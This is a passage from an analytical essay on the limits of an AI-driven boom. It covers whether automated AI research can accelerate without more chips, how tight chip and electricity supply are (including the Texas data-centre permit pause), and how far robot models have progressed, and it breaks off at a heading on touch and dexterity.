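The argument that better algorithms can do without more chips rests on a feedback loop. AI systems help to write better algorithms, which make AI more capable or cheaper to run, and this gives a company more and better automated researchers for the next round. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a company can put improved AI to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. If the loop kept accelerating without more chips or human researchers, the result would be a "software intelligence explosion".

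Ideas get harder to find, which slows the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The loop speeds up only if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles efficiency. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research, though in two of the three fields studied the plausible range extends below 1. With their average figures, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

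That calculation ignores possible shortages of computing power. A company needs chips to run experiments on new ideas, to train models, and to run the finished models, including those that do research. A shortage of chips for any of these uses could slow or stop the loop.

Running the models looks like the smallest problem. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would stop using those chips to serve customers.

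However, an accelerating loop needs the number of AI researchers to keep growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that on fixed chips, AI must both learn new research tasks and need less computing to run, with each improving fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. An AI that only learned new tasks would spread the same computing over more work. The returns from both kinds of improvement must exceed 1. On recent trends, Tadepalli estimates them at 3.45 for learning new tasks and 1.07 for reducing the computing needed to run AI. Allowing for uncertainty, the loop accelerates in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability, and his model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training.

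### Two opposite answers about experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a lack of computing. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff, wages, computing and the price of renting chips. They infer substitutability from how companies respond to prices. If computing gets cheaper relative to wages and companies then use far more of it per researcher, the two are substitutes (σ above 1). If computing per researcher barely changes, they are complements.

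In the baseline version, σ is 2.58, so computing and researchers can easily substitute for each other. When Whitfill and Wu instead use the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models in place of raw computing, σ is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

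The same facts can produce both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company with a constant staff uses 100 times as much of it for research. Computing per researcher has risen by the square of the price change, so σ is 2. But if the company's largest model also takes 100 times as much computing to train, the company can run only as many full-scale experiments as before, and each costs ten times as much relative to wages. The number of experiments per researcher has not changed despite the higher price, so σ is 0. Which measure is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to test ideas at nearly full size.

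Both estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This makes the number of full-scale experiments the same for every company in every year, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. When they calculate the price of computing differently, the baseline σ drops to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to show whether the inputs are substitutes or complements.

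Any σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration on fixed chips, unless each idea makes further ideas so much easier to find that human researchers could have started an explosion without AI. But progress could still speed up a great deal before reaching its maximum rate. Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that unlimited AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast if σ were about 0.83 (ρ = −0.2 in his notation). If researchers and chips are equally important, the same formula gives a maximum of twice as fast when σ is 0.5.

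### Whether small experiments are enough

A commenter on Davidson's post argued that history contradicts strong complementarity between researchers and raw computing. The computing available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, and human research effort perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, companies would by now have far more computing than their researchers could use and would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on it, but this has not happened.

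Davidson found this persuasive against the raw-computing version, but less persuasive against the version with full-scale experiments. Models have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of full-scale experiments a company can run has probably not changed much.

The commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but a staff who think ten times more slowly. This company would surely make much slower progress, so it would be a strange coincidence if faster thinking stopped helping at exactly the speed of today's researchers. Davidson replied that today's researchers already ask for more computing, which the slower staff would have no use for. His reply shows that experiments are scarce now, but smarter researchers might still get more out of each one.

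Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and test. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already use very small models to predict some results at larger scale, and might learn to predict more. If the number of chips stayed fixed, progress might therefore come in a burst, then slow once AI had found most of the improvements that small experiments can reveal.

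Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* emphasises that better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. If a tenfold gain in efficiency lets a company train last year's model with a tenth of the computing, it can run ten times as many experiments on models of that quality. But if it uses the gain to train a better model with all the original computing, a full-scale test of that model takes as much computing as before.

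### Algorithms that need large models

Training computing could limit the loop even if experiments did not, because some algorithms work well only in large models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the computing used for training, and "min" means the smaller of the two. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A alone to 10,000 does not increase capability, because the company lacks the computing to use the better algorithms. If T then rises to 10,000 as well, capability reaches 100 million, compared with 1 million if T had risen alone.

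Real algorithms are less extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others in which algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 2.5 a year in the largest models and only 1.5 in small ones. The difference may partly reflect what companies were looking for. A company that expects to have ten times as many chips next year has little reason to search for algorithms that suit its present supply, and might find some if that supply stopped growing.

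### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate without more computing or staff. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks. By their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about seven points. Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so the loop would sustain itself only if those seven points tripled research output in turn. They put the threshold at roughly 15% more research output per point.

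Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at the company reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that figure were right and AI had given them no help at the start, their productivity would have risen by only about 9% for each point. A rise of 15% per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers do not speed up the parts of research that depend on computing. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger.

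This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year, which counts improvements at every stage of building a model. If that estimate is right and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which a gain of 9% would exceed. Tadepalli finds the same weakness in his own forecast, where uncertainty about efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result and uncertainty about σ accounts for only 2%.

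Anthropic has said it sees no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. Outsiders can do little to check this claim. METR published an independent assessment of Anthropic's research on 5 November 2026, but according to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### How fast the supply of chips is growing

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown faster, fourfold a year. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of the world's new computing power would rise tenfold in about five years. A company whose own supply grew 2.5-fold a year while its models grew fourfold could run about 38% fewer full-scale experiments each year than the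 year before. So training runs will probably have to grow more slowly, even if nothing disrupts the supply of chips.

Most of the past growth in computing power came from higher spending. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has risen about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, while the computing power a dollar buys has risen only 1.5-fold a year. Investment cannot keep growing that fast for long. At that rate, the four American companies that planned to spend over $350 billion on data centres in 2025 would spend almost $14 trillion in 2029, about half of American GDP in 2023.

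AI companies' sales help pay for chips, which creates a second feedback loop. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. But Cunningham and colleagues note that investors still finance much of what these companies spend, so the supply of chips depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn.

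Manufacturing capacity also limits how many chips companies can buy, however much they spend. AI processors need large amounts of memory, and SK Hynix, a South Korean memory manufacturer, expects the shortage of memory chips to last through 2030. SK Hynix knows a good deal about how soon new plants will open, but its forecast deserves some caution because it benefits when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts. Chip plants take years to build, and they need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and are also slow to make. Data centres need sites and power as well. Opponents in the United States helped to stop at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

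### Whether chips are the binding constraint

Queues and lead times suggest that chips are a tight limit. Prices are harder to interpret, because they may partly reflect Nvidia's dominance of the market for AI chips. The best AI researchers also earn very high salaries, which suggests that companies are short of talent as well as computing.

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much AI companies would gain from relaxing each limit. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise. For now, how companies divide their computing is a useful clue. Cunningham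 and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. OpenAI is unlikely to have done this if experiments were of little use.

AI could relax the limit soonest by improving chip designs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped Google 65% more TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter. The newer chips were more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled, and each chip did about a fifth more work on average. AI already helps engineers design chips, and a design that doubled the computing from the same silicon and memory would match about nine months of growth at the present rate. Manufacturers would still need time to test and produce it.

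Automating the factories would take longer. Chan and colleagues suggest that robots could eventually automate chip production, but companies would first have to develop suitable robots and install them. This could raise output in the 2030s, but it is unlikely to do much to ease a shortage that starts causing problems in 2027.

### Which benefits have to wait for chips

Benefits that AI can already provide need the least new hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment in chips stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would make a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper each year. A job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years, and most of the saving would come from algorithms. Advice, translation and routine programming could therefore spread widely without a large increase in chip production. Cyber-defence is an exception,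 because defenders need newer and larger models whenever attackers have them.

Chips matter more for abilities that AI does not yet have, since companies use chips to find new algorithms and train larger models. A chip shortage over the next few years would probably delay these abilities, but estimates of σ conflict, so the length of the delay is unclear. The shortage would affect medical benefits mainly through this delay. Once AI could do a biologist's thinking, a single large company might have enough chips to run the millions of copies in Amodei's scenario, and laboratories and trials would then limit progress more than computing.

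Making material goods cheap would require far more chips, because AI would have to direct work throughout the economy and control large numbers of robots. Even the 100 million simulated workers that Erdil and Besiroglu took as the upper limit in 2023 would be too few to replace most human labour. If the world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would grow tenfold in about two and a half years and a hundredfold in about five. If investment stopped growing and only the computing power per dollar improved, at 1.5-fold a year, the amount of computing power bought each year would take more than eleven years to grow a hundredfold.

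## Electricity, for data centres and for everything else

More chips are useless without the electricity to run them. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as saying that "every data center in the future will be power-limited". People who hope for cheap housing and goods often also claim that material abundance needs far more energy than the world now produces. The two claims involve very different amounts of energy, though writers tend to merge them. The extra electricity that data centres will probably use by 2030 is less than 1% of what it would take to double the world's material output.

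### From the power station to the server

A data centre needs a power station with capacity to spare, lines to carry the current and transformers to lower the voltage. It also needs building and pollution permits, and permission to connect to the grid. In the United States, the grid operator first simulates how the project would change power flows at peak demand, and estimates the cost of any upgrades. If the developer accepts the cost, the operator designs the physical connection and estimates the cost again. The developer then signs an agreement, and the utility starts building.

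New power stations go through a separate queue that works in much the same way. According to Works in Progress, their median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Agreements signed in 2023 took a median of 34 months to reach. Applying costs little, so developers submit speculative requests, sometimes for the same project in several places. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests they made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo later studies that assumed upgrades nobody will now build.

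Equipment is scarce too. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. A factory that can build 100 turbines a year but receives 170 orders adds more than eight months to its waiting list every year. Electrical transformers have been so hard to get that OpenAI almost considered assembling its own, a manager there told The Information.

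Data centre developers ask for a grid connection within one or two years, but EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, says that the grid investments needed to serve them take five to ten years or more. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for the most powerful AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, the record would be 64 times higher by the end of a five-year grid project.

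Larry Ellison of Oracle said that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, could grow to 20 buildings. But The Information reported that the grid could power only eight without new transmission lines, which would take several years to build.

### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA projects about 950 TWh in 2030, close to what it projected a year earlier. A power station running continuously at one gigawatt (GW) generates 8.76 TWh a year, so 950 TWh would take about 108 GW of continuous output.

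That figure is only coincidentally close to the one in EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper with Epoch AI that projects over 100 GW by 2030. EPRI's figure is the peak capacity of AI data centres alone. The IEA's is the actual consumption of all data centres, including those not used for AI. At the 70% utilisation that EPRI assumes, 100 GW of AI capacity would use about 613 TWh a year. That is about a third more than the IEA's projection for AI data centres, which is about 465 TWh according to Tech Jack Solutions' *IEA* summary.

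The two sources agree more closely about the present. The IEA expects AI data centres to triple their electricity consumption between 2025 and 2030, which implies about 155 TWh in 2025, or 25 GW of capacity at 70% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates about 30 GW at the end of 2025. EPRI had assumed only 10 GW for 2025 and growth of 60 to 70% a year. Starting from 30 GW, growth of 27% a year would reach 100 GW by the end of 2030, so the August 2025 projection, which looked bold at the time, now looks rather cautious. The IEA expects slower growth than most AI companies do because it thinks shortages of equipment and grid connections will limit growth.

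Forecasts of this kind have been badly wrong before. Lovins (2025) recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry claimed computers would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Data centres use 4 to 5% of it today. Lovins warns that rapid gains in efficiency could leave investors with more than $100 billion of unnecessary data centres and power stations. So far, though, use has grown faster than efficiency. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. It also finds that AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, partly because agents and video generators can need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply.

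Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity. They accounted for 1.5% of demand in 2025, by the IEA's figures, and should reach about 3% in 2030. World electricity use is about 32,000 TWh a year, and it grew by 3% in 2025. At that rate, world demand grows as much in six months as data centre demand is likely to grow in five years.

Data centres take a much larger share of electricity in the places where they cluster. EPRI estimates that they use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity and could use 41 to 59% of it by 2030, compared with 9 to 17% for the whole United States. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers.

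### Whether power is the binding constraint

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Works in Progress agrees that power is the bottleneck but argues that America has enough electricity and that the difficulty is delivering it. Grid operators build for a peak that lasts a few hours a year. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024.

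This is right about most hours of the year but less reassuring about the few when demand peaks. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, forecasts a shortage in the summer of 2028. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, failed to buy enough future generating capacity in 2025, although the total cost of its auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year. Both grids will need more power stations to meet peak demand unless some customers agree to use less at those times.

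The constraint also differs between countries. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, treats usable computing as the smaller of the power available and the power that the installed chips could draw. By this measure, America is limited by power and China by chips, since American export controls cut it off from the best ones. The technology analyst Rui Ma toured China's AI centres and reported that people there consider energy a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025).

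Treating the smaller of chip supply and power supply as the limit makes sense for a finished data centre, where chips sit idle if there isn't enough power. It is less convincing for a whole country over several years, because companies that plan ahead order both and run short of both. If American companies were short only of power, they would stop competing for chips, yet memory for AI chips is also scarce.

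Companies building AI data centres can afford the power they need. EPRI's figures imply that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $37 billion, half of it for chips. A gas power station of the same size costs around $2.5 billion, at the price given in Works in Progress. If a company has already bought the chips, and they stay useful for five years, leaving them idle for one year wastes about $3.7 billion, more than the power station would cost. Companies in that position will pay a very high price to get electricity sooner. This may be why Epoch AI calls power "less of a bottleneck than you think" while many executives complain about it.

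### Ways around the grid

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data centre in Memphis in 2024 that could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site. Other developers are copying it. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but only about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building.

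On-site gas has two drawbacks apart from pollution. The IEA calculates that developers have to install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than they use, because an AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half of its capacity within a second and because turbines need maintenance. Developers also have to wait in the same queue for turbines as everybody else. The IEA therefore doubts that on-site gas will be faster for the industry as a whole, even though it was faster for xAI.

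Meeting flexible demand requires much less new equipment. Works in Progress cites a study that found room for 76 GW of new demand across most of the United States if the new customers disconnected from the grid for 22 hours a year (0.25% of the time), in stretches of a few hours that batteries could cover. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University report that estimates the room at roughly 100 GW. Both figures exceed the roughly 50 GW that EPRI expects all American AI data centres to need in 2030.

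These estimates probably make the problem look too easy. Spare capacity in one state does little for a data centre in another, and Abilene lacked a transmission line. Varun Sivaram was launching a company to promote this kind of flexibility when he told Mother Jones (2025) that the country could have the 100 GW "by doing absolutely nothing". Still, 22 hours a year is little to give up for a connection that arrives years earlier, and grid operators could offer the option by changing their rules. ERCOT already lets power stations connect before the upgrades are complete if they accept cuts to their output at busy times, which is largely why its queue moves faster than any other in the country.

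### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to join the Texas grid and paused new connections until the audit was finished (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Large customers had by then asked for an estimated 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The state's record demand is a little over 90 GW.

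Even the chairman of the state's utility commission said much of that queue was never going to be built (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). In September ERCOT left 373 projects requesting more than 300 GW out of the first group it would study. Requests from the remaining 362 still totalled 191.8 GW, roughly twice the record demand, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026).

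On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). The regulator resumed its reviews on 16 November, two weeks after Abbott lost his bid for re-election. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. ERCOT was still working on the audit at the start of December. It was due on the 10th, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

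The permit freeze lasted only eight weeks, compared with a median of 34 months for a grid agreement. A promised moratorium may matter more. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that Gina Hinojosa, who takes office as governor in January 2027, has promised to halt permits until legislators pass new rules. Residents object to the noise, the water use and the risk of higher bills. Spare generating capacity might reduce the risk of higher bills, but it would not address the noise or water use.

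### What doubling material output would take

The IEA says 13 exajoules is 3% of the world's final energy consumption, the energy that reaches users as fuel, heat or electricity. The total is therefore about 430 exajoules, or 120,000 TWh, nearly four times the world's electricity use.

The share of the world's energy that goes into making and moving goods depends on which uses are counted. If it is half, doubling material output at today's energy intensity would take another 60,000 TWh a year. Doubling all other uses too, such as travel and heating, would bring the increase to 120,000 TWh a year. These amounts are about 130 and 260 times the increase that the IEA expects from data centres by 2030. Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so an electrified economy would need less, though the saving may not be large enough to change the scale of the problem.

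China's recent construction gives an idea of how fast a country can add generating capacity. It connected 429 GW in 2024, 83% of it wind and solar, according to an analyst cited by the Delaware Valley Journal. If that capacity runs at a quarter of its maximum output on average, it supplies about 940 TWh a year. The capacity China added in one year could therefore power all the world's data centres in 2030.

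Supplying enough electricity for material abundance is a much bigger job. The table shows how many years it would take if annual additions started at 940 TWh and grew at various rates. It excludes the retirement of old plants and what the rest of the world builds.

| Growth in yearly additions | Another 60,000 TWh | Another 120,000 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 years | 128 years |
| 20% a year | 14 years | 18 years |
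| Doubling every year | 6 years | 7 years |

How fast construction speeds up matters far more than the size of the target. If construction sped up by 20% a year, even a tenfold rise in material output would take only 26 to 30 years. Energy supply could nearly keep up with robot factories that doubled their capacity every year, as in the industrial explosion, but only if the factories that make solar panels and cables doubled theirs too.

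Solar power can grow quickly from a small base. Its maximum output in Texas rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, or more than 50% a year. As solar grew, power lost value in the hours when solar was plentiful. Works in Progress reports that power at one in the afternoon was worth 93% as much as power at the most expensive hour in 2020, and 39% as much in 2025. Additional panels are worth less without storage, so panels and storage are complements. Developers responded by adding 8.6 GW of batteries.

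Batteries that can supply full power for four hours cost about $1,300 per kilowatt. At the same rate, sixteen hours of storage, enough for a long night, would cost about $5,200 per kilowatt, twice as much as a gas power station. Battery prices fell by almost 99% between 1990 and 2024, or about 12% a year. At that pace, the cost of overnight storage would halve in a little over five years, so it could be affordable by the early 2030s. Storing solar power from summer for winter would cost far more, so countries far from the equator would still need wind, nuclear power, gas or long power lines.

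Nuclear power could help data centres more than the wider economy. Data-centre operators have signed conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. If all of these reactors were built and ran 90% of the time, they would produce about 355 TWh a year. That would cover three quarters of the growth in data-centre demand to 2030, but at most 0.6% of the electricity needed to double material output. The reactors are unlikely to be ready by 2030 because their designs are still unproven.

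No fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid. Producing 60,000 TWh a year would take almost 7,000 one-gigawatt fusion plants. If the first opened in 2035 and the number doubled every two years, there would be enough around 2060. Fusion might make energy cheaper in the second half of the century, but abundance in the 2030s would have to rely mainly on technologies that factories already produce.

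The IEA itself expects faster growth from AI to raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4% in 2035, because it assumes the growth will come mostly from rich countries' service industries, which use little energy. That forecast is reasonable if AI makes lawyers and programmers more productive, but it is of little use for estimating demand in an economy that builds twice as many houses.

Energy therefore causes local delays for AI itself, at least until 2030, and for medical benefits, which use little power beyond computing. It becomes a global limit if material output is to double within about a decade, because the supply of new power would have to grow by more than 20% every year.

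### How much AI could shorten the wait

Power stations wait a median of 55 months to connect to the grid, and the median time to reach a connection agreement is about 34 months. The difference of 21 months is only a rough estimate of construction time, because the two medians describe different groups of projects. On that estimate, projects would connect about 2.6 times as fast if AI made the studies and negotiations before the agreement instantaneous.

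That is too optimistic for AI alone. Software can run a power-flow simulation overnight, but a developer still has to decide whether to pay for an upgrade, and residents still have to accept a power line. Quick and reliable estimates might also shrink the queue, because slow answers encourage speculative requests, which cause further delays. Works in Progress goes further and proposes auctioning places in a fast queue, which would discourage weak projects even without AI.

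AI can also find spare capacity in existing lines and detect failing transformers. Energy companies have been slow to use it for this, and in an IEA survey they blamed a lack of digital skills more than anything else. AI agents could supply some of those skills within a few years. Shortening the 21 months of construction is harder, because it requires producing turbines and transformers faster and having enough electricians, or machines that can do their work.

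## Robots and physical work

Robots need software that controls their movements, data to train that software, and hardware (hands, touch sensors, motors and batteries) that is good and cheap enough. Engineers could solve any one of these problems well before the others. If robots stay clumsy, cheap housing and goods will depend on specialised machines and on making better use of human workers.

### Moravec's paradox

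In 1988, the computer scientist Hans Moravec observed that machines good at chess still lacked "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility" (quoted in *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*). Jones and Tonetti cite this observation, known as Moravec's paradox. When a computer beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, a person had to move its pieces.

That example comes from *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) by Physical Intelligence, an American company that builds AI models for robots. The company explains the paradox by evolution. Our ancestors had to handle objects every day but rarely had to do calculus, so our brains handle objects without conscious effort, and we can't describe how we do it. Programmers therefore can't turn the skill into rules, and language models can't learn it from the web because nobody posts instructions for moving an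 arm to scrub a greasy pan. On this account, physical work is hard for machines mainly because the data is missing, and the gap could close as fast as companies can collect that data.

Robots that do backflips can struggle to pick up a glass of water, as speakers at a conference held by Fortune (2025) pointed out. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, writes that robots can learn to walk, fly and flip in simulation. But grasping depends on friction and tiny changes of shape that are very hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass.

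### How companies train robot models

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model that Physical Intelligence announced in April. Training starts from a vision-language model, which has learned from text and images what an air fryer looks like and what it is for. The engineers add a smaller network that produces movements. The combined model receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "open the fridge door". It plans a short series of movements, the robot carries out some of them, and the model receives new camera images.

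The model learns movements mostly from demonstrations. According to IEEE Spectrum, a person usually steers the robot by moving a second copy of it or using a virtual reality headset, and records a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times.

Adding recordings can make a model worse if the demonstrators use different methods. If half of them reach round the left of a cup and half round the right, a model that averages their movements will make the robot knock the cup over. Ai and colleagues therefore label recordings with the speed and quality of the work, and sometimes add a picture of the intended result. The model can then learn even from failures, and users can ask it for fast, high-quality work.

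General AI models can't yet replace this training. In an Anthropic test, language models that controlled a robot arm's movements directly completed at most 5.5% of the tasks, though they did better when they could call on models already trained for robots. On a set of household tasks, Physical Intelligence's robot model succeeded 52% of the time on average after further training, with less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. An ordinary vision-language model given the same further training never succeeded. So algorithms and robot data are complements in robotics, at least for now.

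### What robots can do so far

*Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reviewed the evidence task by task in February 2026. The table shows some of the findings. Most of the success rates come from the companies themselves.

| Task | Success rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in warehouses (Amazon, Boston Dynamics) | Over 99%, according to roboticists | In commercial use, in places arranged to suit the robots |
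| Folding napkins (DYNA Robotics) | 99.4% | More than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, at 60% of human speed |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs (CATL) | 99% | In a factory, at human speed |
| Sorting parcels (Figure) | 95% | One unedited hour, at a quarter of human speed |
| Folding clothes (Physical Intelligence) | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | At a tenth of human speed or less for jeans |
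| Threading shoelaces (ByteDance) | 83% | At a fifth of human speed, with no evidence that it works on other shoes |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | No complete attempt | A robot positioned planks while a person drove the screws |

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer, but no robot had tried to wire the cramped inside of one. Rivière and Denain conclude that robots work well where the surroundings are controlled or small errors do no harm. They think the main obstacle is poor transfer, meaning that robots need a lot of retraining to handle new objects, places and tasks.

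Physical Intelligence claims to have improved transfer in its π0.7 model. The company had the model fold T-shirts with two heavy industrial arms, for which it had collected no folding data. The model succeeded about 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. That matched the success rate of human operators who averaged 375 hours of experience steering robots but were trying the task on these arms for the first time.

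In another test, π0.7 put a sweet potato into an air fryer. Its success rate rose from 5% in an early version to 95% after the researchers spent half an hour rewording the instructions, BusinessGhana reports. The Decoder doubts that the task was really new to the model. Physical Intelligence found two training recordings in which a robot closed an air fryer. The model also couldn't carry out a long job, such as making toast, from a single command, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026).

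Success rates tend to be lower when the developer doesn't choose the test. According to a Chinese news report, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026), the best average success rate on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks, was 36% on 1 December 2026. Models from Nvidia and OpenAI scored lower. Errors in the simulation may account for some of the failures, but the result makes it hard to believe that robots can already do general manual work.

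Robots that sometimes need human help can still be useful. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot running an earlier Physical Intelligence model in a commercial laundry worked without help 92% of the time. If requests for help never overlapped, one remote operator could handle the other 8% for 12 such robots. If each robot worked at a quarter of human speed, the 12 would do the work of three people.

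By October, Physical Intelligence had opened its models to other robot makers, who still have to upload data and adapt the model to each job (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Two weeks later, Dina reported that the company had conceded that real-world applications "are not easy" (*Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, 2026).

### How much data robots need

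Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. As of August 2025, the largest dataset from remotely operated robots covered about one year. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years, though he expects one much sooner. He doubts that simulation or online video will solve the data shortage. Simulations get contact between objects wrong, and software can't reliably recover exact finger movements from YouTube's roughly 35,000 years of video.

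Collecting the data would take 100,000 years only if companies never collected it any faster. If their total doubled every year, they would have 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. Robots at work could produce that amount sooner. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each recording 20 hours a day, would take 12 years, and 100,000 robots would take just over one year.

Goldberg suggests that companies combine AI with conventional engineering to make robots that are reliable at one job, sell them, and use the data from their work to teach them related jobs. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from parcel-sorting machines. But quantity alone isn't enough. If all of Amazon's more than one million robotic units recorded their work, they would pass 100,000 years of data within two months, but most of it would show machines repeating a few simple movements.

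Robots may also need much less data than language models did, because they can start from what those models have learned. At nine hours per task, even 10,000 tasks would take only about ten years of recordings. Physical Intelligence's success rate with nine hours per task was just 52%, so reliable robots will need more data, but perhaps not thousands of times more. Video may also become more useful, since the company reported in December 2025 that its larger models learn better from videos of people (Physical Intelligence lists the work among its research). Goldberg is probably right that varied data from real work is scarce, but the 100,000-year figure is a poor guide to how long the scarcity will last.

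### Touch and dexterity

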